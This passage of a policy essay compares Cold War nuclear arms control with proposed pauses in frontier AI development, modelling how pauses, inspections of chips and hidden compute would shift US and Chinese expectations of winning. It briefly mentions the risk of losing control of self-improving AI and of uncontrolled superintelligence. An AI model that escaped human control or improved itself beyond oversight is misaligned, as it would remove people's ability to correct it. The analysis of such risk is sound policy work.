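The agreements also did not convince either side that the other had stopped trying to win. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how the Soviet modernization program of the 1970s made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable and led to a massive American buildup. In 1980 Western analysts still disagreed about whether Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be won, and both camps had plenty of quotations and statistics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View*. If the 1968 study reflected what Soviet leaders thought, they had privately judged nuclear war unwinnable, yet Americans spent the next decade fearing that the Soviets expected to win one.

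### Whether the superpowers accepted a stalemate

Many scholars of the period believe that once two countries can each absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a nuclear war, and building more or better weapons is pointless. They call this the theory of the nuclear revolution. The superpowers both had this ability in the 1960s but kept racing, and the theory's defenders usually blamed military bureaucracies and domestic politics.

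Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), argues that American leaders raced because they thought it paid. He studied decisions by the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations from 1969 to 1979. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable XXIII-11*, set out his argument and debate it with him. The steps are roughly these:

1. A small technical change can make a country doubt that enough of its weapons would survive an attack.
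2. That doubt is useful to its rival even if the stalemate never ends. It can make the country more cautious, force it to spend money on protection, and reassure the rival's allies.
3. The United States was better at technology, and the Soviet Union was better at building weapons in large numbers.
4. The United States therefore gained from capping numbers while leaving quality free.

On this account, SALT I was a way to compete. Vipin Narang, one of the reviewers, writes, "If one has a qualitative advantage, parity is your best friend." Green also quotes James Schlesinger, then defense secretary, who told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

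The advantage was real. A former senior intelligence official told Green and his co-author Austin Long that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every Soviet missile submarine at sea "on a signal". In a 1976 assessment, the State Department expected the MX, a planned American missile, to put nearly 90% of Soviet strategic warheads at risk from a first strike by the mid-1980s, which it called "a reasonably close approximation" of a disarming strike. Long and Green, who studied Soviet reactions, find that Moscow took the danger seriously. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that nuclear weapons did not end competition for power.

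Charles Glaser, who helped develop the theory Green attacks, replies that the stalemate held because Soviet submarines were most exposed when Soviet land-based missiles were very hard to destroy. He also finds few documents in which American leaders said they were pursuing better weapons to escape retaliation. But he concedes that the Soviet Union probably had reason to doubt its future ability to retaliate, and that the theory will need some revision. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, is less accommodating and says that Green attacks a straw man.

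Fiona Cunningham raises the different objection that American leaders never explained how a better arsenal would give them leverage in a crisis if the Soviet Union could still destroy a handful of American cities. She adds that China behaved much as the theory predicts, keeping a small force for retaliation and not trying to match its rivals. So rivals can accept this kind of stalemate, even if the superpowers did not fully accept it.

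The two sides also dispute why SALT I did not limit MIRVs. Glaser points to military opposition, which American negotiators thought could defeat any treaty in the Senate. Green's documents give another reason. A ban would have required the United States to stop testing first, and Nixon's advisers feared that Congress would never let testing resume, even if the Soviet Union cheated. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union could drag out the talks and catch up. Green's evidence is stronger here because it comes from records of the discussions, while Glaser relies on later memoirs and secondhand reports.

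Green and Glaser disagree less about the facts than about what an advantage short of victory was worth. Green himself says that the stalemate lasted throughout the Cold War and that American leaders often acknowledged it. They accepted that they could not win a nuclear war without intolerable losses, but still thought the arms race might gain them something. In another Virginia Military Institute essay, the military historian David Glantz similarly says that both superpowers recognized that starting a world war was irrational but kept maneuvering for a better position.

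That weakens premise 1 as well as premise 3. The superpowers agreed to real limits while at least one of them still sought a usable advantage, although the limits did not end the contest. Acceptance of mutual vulnerability could also be short-lived. According to Narang, the Carter administration accepted it when it took office in 1977 but was pursuing weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces a year later.

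### Star Wars, Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, as a way out of mutual vulnerability. It was a research program on defenses, some of them in space, that might destroy missiles in flight. Two years later, in Geneva, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, the formula that Trump and Xi repeated in Shenzhen. Reagan evidently saw no conflict between the declaration and SDI, so a government can admit that it is in a stalemate while still trying to escape it.

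At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate their long-range ballistic missiles, and discussed getting rid of nuclear weapons altogether. Gorbachev insisted that SDI research stay in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without a deal. Reagan had promised to share the finished system, but nothing could enforce that promise, which is the problem Fearon describes. Gorbachev did not believe him, and remarked that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

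Four months later Gorbachev dropped the link between SDI and intermediate-range missiles. In December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch.

Reagan had not given up on SDI, so the change was mainly on the Soviet side. Soviet scientists had been arguing that cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and extra warheads, could defeat any missile shield. Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, said publicly in February 1987 that Gorbachev should stop making other agreements depend on limits to SDI. The technical advice was probably not Gorbachev's only reason, since he also wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West. But SDI stopped blocking an agreement once the Soviets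 feared it less, even though Reagan still hoped it would work.

INF covered only one class of weapons. The negotiations over long-range missiles and bombers took until 1991. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) argues that the United States won those negotiations and used them to tip the nuclear balance in its favor. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, and the resulting treaty, START I, reflected the American version. As in the Rhodesian settlement, a party could try to win through the agreement itself.

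### How far the comparison with AI goes

Premise 3 is false if taken literally. Soviet planners concluded, without fighting a nuclear war, that they could not win one, and Soviet leaders became less afraid of SDI before anyone had built it. AI rivals could in principle change their minds in the same way, but they would have much less evidence to rely on.

A second-strike force needs to be able to do unacceptable damage after an attack, even if the rival's force is larger. The Soviet Union could therefore create a stalemate while it was still behind, and both it and the United States could recognize the stalemate by comparing what would survive an attack with what it would take to destroy a country. AI has no known equivalent of "enough", so neither country can tell from a gap measured in months whether the follower is safe. The nearest equivalent may still be a nuclear force with enough submarines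 and launchers to survive whatever an AI-equipped attacker could do.

Evidence of who was ahead was also easier to see in the nuclear competition. From the 1960s, rivals could count each other's missile silos by satellite and detect large nuclear tests from abroad. Chips and data centers are visible too, but they are a poorer guide to who is ahead. The Cold War also had hidden advantages. The American ability to track Soviet submarines was among the government's most closely guarded secrets, and this kind of advantage kept the competition going after the numbers of weapons had evened out. An AI lead is more like the submarine tracking than the silos, because each side can hope that it has a secret advantage and fear that its rival does.

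SDI is the closest precedent for using expert advice to reduce fear of a future technology. But Soviet scientists knew the physics that a laser or an interceptor would have to obey, so they could judge how to defeat a system that did not exist yet. Nobody can be as confident about what a superintelligence would be unable to do. Experts could still study particular steps in the argument for decisive advantage, such as whether better sensors could find submarines, and a convincing answer on one step might matter as much as a general theory.

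The superpowers also had time to misjudge their prospects and recover. Twenty-three years passed between the first Soviet bomb and SALT I. In that time the United States survived losing its monopoly on the atomic bomb and then on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union backed down over Cuba and went on to build a larger missile force. Rivals racing for a decisive advantage in AI may not be able to recover from losing once.

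## Whether a pause would change expectations or lock them in

American and Soviet leaders had decades to reconsider who could win the arms race. A pause in frontier AI development, meaning an agreed or imposed halt or slowdown, might give today's rivals time to do the same. It might also protect the leading side's position and leave both sides expecting to win once it ended. Which effect is stronger depends on which activities stop, who has to stop and what happens afterward.

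### What would stop, and for whom

The strictest recent proposal comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1, which was public in January 2025, took about four times that many, so the ban would rule out even new training runs of that size. Governments would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, track down existing AI chips, and require any group of more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to stay in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, so the halt might last decades.

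The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, would slow development down instead. Its *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends the plan but doesn't predict that it will happen. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains how it would work. The two governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same rate, and everyone in the world can use the results. In the mid-2030s development stops at about the level of the most brilliant people, and those AI systems help work out how to make superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios' *First look*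 that a delay "gives society more time to prepare".

Anthropic has asked only for the option of a pause. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) presents evidence that AI is speeding up the company's research and warns that people could lose control of AI systems able to build their successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the company as saying that a pause would let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up. Anthropic's condition, Fortune (2026) reports, is that well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions".

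These proposals would preserve different leads. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing, and China as ahead in energy and dominant in critical raw materials. They put the two sides at parity in AI models, which is more generous to China than the gap of six to nine months that most other measures suggest. If the United States and China both stopped a single activity, the effects would probably look like this:

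| What stops | What continues | Who gains ground |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Research, chip production, sales of existing models | China in chips, American companies in sales |
| Release of new models | Training inside companies | The United States, which has more computing power |
| AI research | Training with known methods | The United States, for the same reason |
| Production of AI chips | Use of existing chips | The United States, which has the larger stock |

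A pause in training would help China catch up mainly if China could keep improving its chips in the meantime. American officials would therefore want the pause to cover chip production, and Chinese officials would want to leave it out.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", since American companies could no longer use their much larger supply of chips to train better models. But they could still sell the better models they already had, so the lead would not disappear at once. Anthropic expects AI to bring major changes even if models stop improving. In the first weeks of a program to secure important software, its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. A ban that covered only training would leave American companies with the best tools for finding such flaws, and China might object.

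A pause also has to cover enough rivals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic concedes that a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, they think developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

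### How a pause could change minds

A pause would give researchers time to measure the risk of losing control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they may be in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they consider it less bad still, they race. Better evidence of danger could therefore lead two governments to pause instead of race, even if each still thought it could win.

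But research during a pause might make the race look safer. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes the idea that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI. If the research supported its argument, fear of losing control would fade. Research could also remove a reason to hold back by showing that superintelligence is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that uncertainty about this makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed.

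Inspections could correct mistaken beliefs about who is stronger. Under Plan A, each government's auditors would watch most of the other's chips, and companies would publish everything about their AI except the model weights. This would reduce the problem Fearon describes, in which rivals cannot safely prove their strength. But the information might not reveal a stalemate. If the inspectors confirmed that the United States was well ahead, American leaders would have better grounds for expecting to win.

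They would also see chips more easily than ideas. According to Verdict, Anthropic says that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the AI Futures Project itself judges that many of the necessary monitoring systems do not exist yet. The early months of a pause might therefore reveal little about relative strength.

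Seeing a rival comply could also build trust, which matters most in a trust dilemma. But compliance is evidence of trustworthiness only if the rival could have gained by cheating. A laggard that was catching up in chips would have good reason to obey a ban on training, so its compliance would not show what it would do once it had caught up.

### Which side wants the pause first

The worked example from the discussion of bargaining shows what happens when a pause shrinks the leader's advantage. In the version without a catastrophe, winning is worth 100, losing is worth −100, racing subtracts 5 from the payoff, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning. Suppose a temporary pause subtracts nothing, and the laggard uses it to catch up with the leader.

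| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Race now | 35 | −45 |
| Race after a pause, with odds of 70% to 30% | 35 | −45 |
| Race after a pause, with even odds | −5 | −5 |
| Permanent halt | 40 | 40 |

If the odds stay the same, the pause changes neither side's calculation. If they become even, the leader's gain from a permanent halt rises from 5 points to 45. The leader also has less reason to cheat on the halt, because a secret head start would be worth taking only if it added more than 22.5 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning, instead of 2.5. Inspectors could therefore miss small violations without tempting either side to cheat.

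The leader would nevertheless be bargaining from a weaker position. Suppose the two sides can trade concessions and they divide the gains from a permanent halt equally. The leader gets 80 points and the laggard 0 if they settle before the pause, but each gets 40 if they settle after it. The leader therefore wants binding terms before any pause, while the laggard wants to pause first.

A leader might refuse to pause if the talks could fail. Suppose the pause ends either in a permanent halt on even terms or in a race that each side is equally likely to win. The leader prefers to race at once unless it thinks the talks have less than about an 11% chance of failing. The laggard prefers the pause even if the talks are certain to fail.

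This is the problem Fearon describes, in which nobody can enforce a rising power's promises. The political scientist Robert Powell adds in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the declining side may fight immediately, even though both sides would be better off with a lasting settlement. Terms agreed before an AI pause would protect the leader only if they still bound the laggard after it had caught up.

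Plan A has this weakness. Friedman reports that it estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In the worked example, a leader that saw a 48% chance of returning to the race would accept the halt only if its chance of winning that race stayed above about 67%, a loss of at most three percentage points. The example gives no value to the years of safety before a collapse, so a real government might accept a larger loss.

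A pause could also shift power the other way. If the leader used the time to raise its chance of winning above 72.5%, it would prefer racing to a halt on even terms. According to Jake Sullivan, Chinese officials already see American proposals for limits as a trap. They would probably want some assurance that a pause would narrow the gap, which American officials would want to prevent.

### How a pause could keep the hope of winning alive

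Competition shows rivals how strong they are, and a pause would remove some of that evidence. In *Bargaining and War* (2000), R. Harrison Wagner treats fighting as part of bargaining. Two sides that disagree about how a long war would end can fight for a while, learn from the results and settle. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), Branislav Slantchev separates what a side learns from battles, which are hard to fake, from what it learns from its opponent's offers, which may be bluffs. In his model, fighting stops being useful once the two sides have little more to learn from it. El Salvador's 1989 offensive fits this account well, because the army and the guerrillas each learned something from it that they would not have believed from the other's negotiators.

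In AI, new models provide some of this evidence. If a pause had begun in July 2026, before Kimi K3 fell in the rankings, Chinese officials could have kept believing they had almost caught up.

However, rivals learn less from competing in AI than from fighting a war. Companies keep their best models secret for months, and an all-out sprint, which would reveal the most, might also end the contest. A pause would produce less evidence, but it might be worthwhile if inspections replaced enough of what was lost.

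Rivals could also use a pause to prepare to race once it ended. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If research continued at this rate during a two-year halt to training, the first new training run would match one that would have needed nine times as much computation before the halt. Each side could hope that its unpublished ideas were better than the other's. MIRI's ban on research would address this if governments could enforce it. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would leave them fewer unpublished ideas to save up but would also help anyone running a secret project.

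Hidden chips raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and *Introducing Plan A* reports that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if inspectors missed the same share in each country, Chinese leaders would have much more to fear than American leaders. If American labs have about 16 times the computing power of Chinese ones, as the Institute for Progress estimated, 1.5% of the American supply is equal to 24% of the Chinese supply.

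A pause would also relieve much of the pain that might lead the rivals to settle. They would spend less on ever larger training runs and have fewer accidents with new models. Plan A might be especially comfortable, since it projects that AI developed under the deal would make economies grow by double or even triple digits each year. This relief would matter little if the deal lasted, but *Introducing Plan A* calls the deal's collapse the biggest risk of moving too slowly. It notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If the deal collapsed, the rivals would have to return to the question of who would lead in AI, perhaps with better chips and methods than before. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961 ended similarly, with both superpowers still looking for an advantage.

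A pause might cause pain of its own, such as losses for investors or inspections that expose secrets. But rivals could escape this pain by ending the pause, so the pain would not necessarily push them toward a settlement.

### Keeping a lead or giving it away

Some critics think leading companies want a pause because it would keep them ahead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points to the timing of Anthropic's actions, as the company filed confidentially for its stock market listing on 1 June, called for the option of a pause on 4 June and released two advanced models on 9 June. Holger Mueller, an industry analyst cited in the paper, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competitive landscape or slow its rivals to make room for itself. The paper adds that a pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Chinese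 readers have another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic argued in its essay on AI leadership that America's main task was "to avoid squandering our advantage".

The timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but it does not show that a pause would benefit Anthropic commercially. Most of the company's revenue comes from recent models, and it could not release more advanced ones during a full pause. If Chinese developers kept improving their chips, they might also be closer behind when the pause ended. Anthropic's later decision to postpone some of its own training is mild evidence that it would accept some of these disadvantages. It would answer its critics better by naming the terms it would accept, including what would start and end a pause.

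Other critics fear that a pause would give China the lead. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as arguing that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to an American pause that China does not join, and it can also apply to a long joint pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy, which some observers call "fast follow", of accepting a lag in models while taking about ten years to catch up in chips. Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years. Joint control of chip production might slow China's progress in chips, but a ten-year ban that covered only training would give China about as much time as it thinks it needs.

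Plan A's supporters see this as a reason for China to agree. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China is losing, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Friedman replies that the benefits that would attract Beijing, including access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make Washington reject the deal. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

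Friedman is right that monitoring cannot settle who should lead, but his dilemma can be escaped. In the worked example, many divisions of the gains leave both sides better off than racing, including some that compensate the leader for giving up its advantage. The harder problem is making sure the laggard still compensates the leader after catching up.

China may also not think it is losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the United States in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and other areas, and may not believe that trailing by eight months in AI would be fatal. One of Plan A's creators replied beneath the article that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. Both points are plausible, but they suggest that the two governments may want a deal at different times, and an agreement requires both to want one at the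 same time.

*The Selfish Moratorium* argues that both governments could want a pause out of self-interest, for much the same reason *The Manhattan Trap* gives: an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. The essay contrasts superintelligence with the atomic bomb, whose designers understood how it would work and could test it. Nobody knows exactly where superintelligence begins or how a system beyond that point would behave. A government might therefore prefer a mutual pause even if it distrusted its rival and expected to win.

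This argument challenges premise 1, since it does not require anyone to perceive a stalemate. But in the underlying model, for some parameter values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the leader is far enough ahead to be careful and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake it. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the temptation to cut corners on safety is also greatest when the two are nearly level.

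That last result complicates the case for letting a pause even the odds. If small differences decide the race, even a minor violation could gain a cheater more than the 22.5 percentage points needed to make cheating tempting. Parity would give the leader a stronger reason to accept a permanent halt, but both governments might then need very reliable inspections to maintain the halt.

The KU Leuven researchers admit that the major powers' investments and rhetoric suggest they still think racing is worth the risk. They argue this may be changing, citing opinion polls, open letters and the creation of government safety institutes. These are signs of wider concern but weak evidence of what Trump and Xi would give up.

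### Telling the two effects apart

How a pause ends could shape expectations more than how it begins. A fixed end date would encourage each side to stockpile for the restart. Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt only when certain conditions are met, such as a record of several years of solving alignment problems. That would make it harder to time a sprint for the restart, though the side that expected to win could insist that the conditions had been met. Plan A's rising ceiling avoids a single restart, but the two governments would have to keep agreeing on when to raise it and which new methods to allow. In the scenario, the American president and Xi settle one dispute over a training method by bargaining, threatening and yelling at each other. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to sign an agreement with no better procedure than this.

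Small steps would ease the problem Powell described. The United States might relax some chip controls each time China opened more data centers to inspectors, so that neither had to trust the other with a large shift in power. Friedman likewise recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Reversible concessions are easier to accept because the leader can still return to the race with most of its advantage, but for the same reason they do less to change its expectations.

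Destroying chips would do much more to end hopes of a sprint. Scher and colleagues say that if the coalition dismantled existing chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI safely. Their proposal therefore relies on inspectors and enforcement to stop a government that decides to break out of the agreement.

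During a pause, the rivals' spending would be better evidence of what they expected than their speeches. If a country bought far more chips than its permitted uses of AI required, it would probably be preparing to race again. Private forecasts would be better evidence still. Each government could record its estimated chance of winning a resumed race before the pause and again after a year of inspections, though outsiders might not see the estimates for decades.

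Whether each side renewed the pause would help show why it wanted one. A leader might happily extend a pause that kept it ahead, but if it extended one that it knew was eroding its lead, it would be giving up something it would miss if the agreement collapsed, as a party does in serious negotiation. A laggard that pulled out after drawing level had probably been using the pause to catch up, while one that stayed and kept allowing inspections would show that it wanted restraint for some reason other than being behind.
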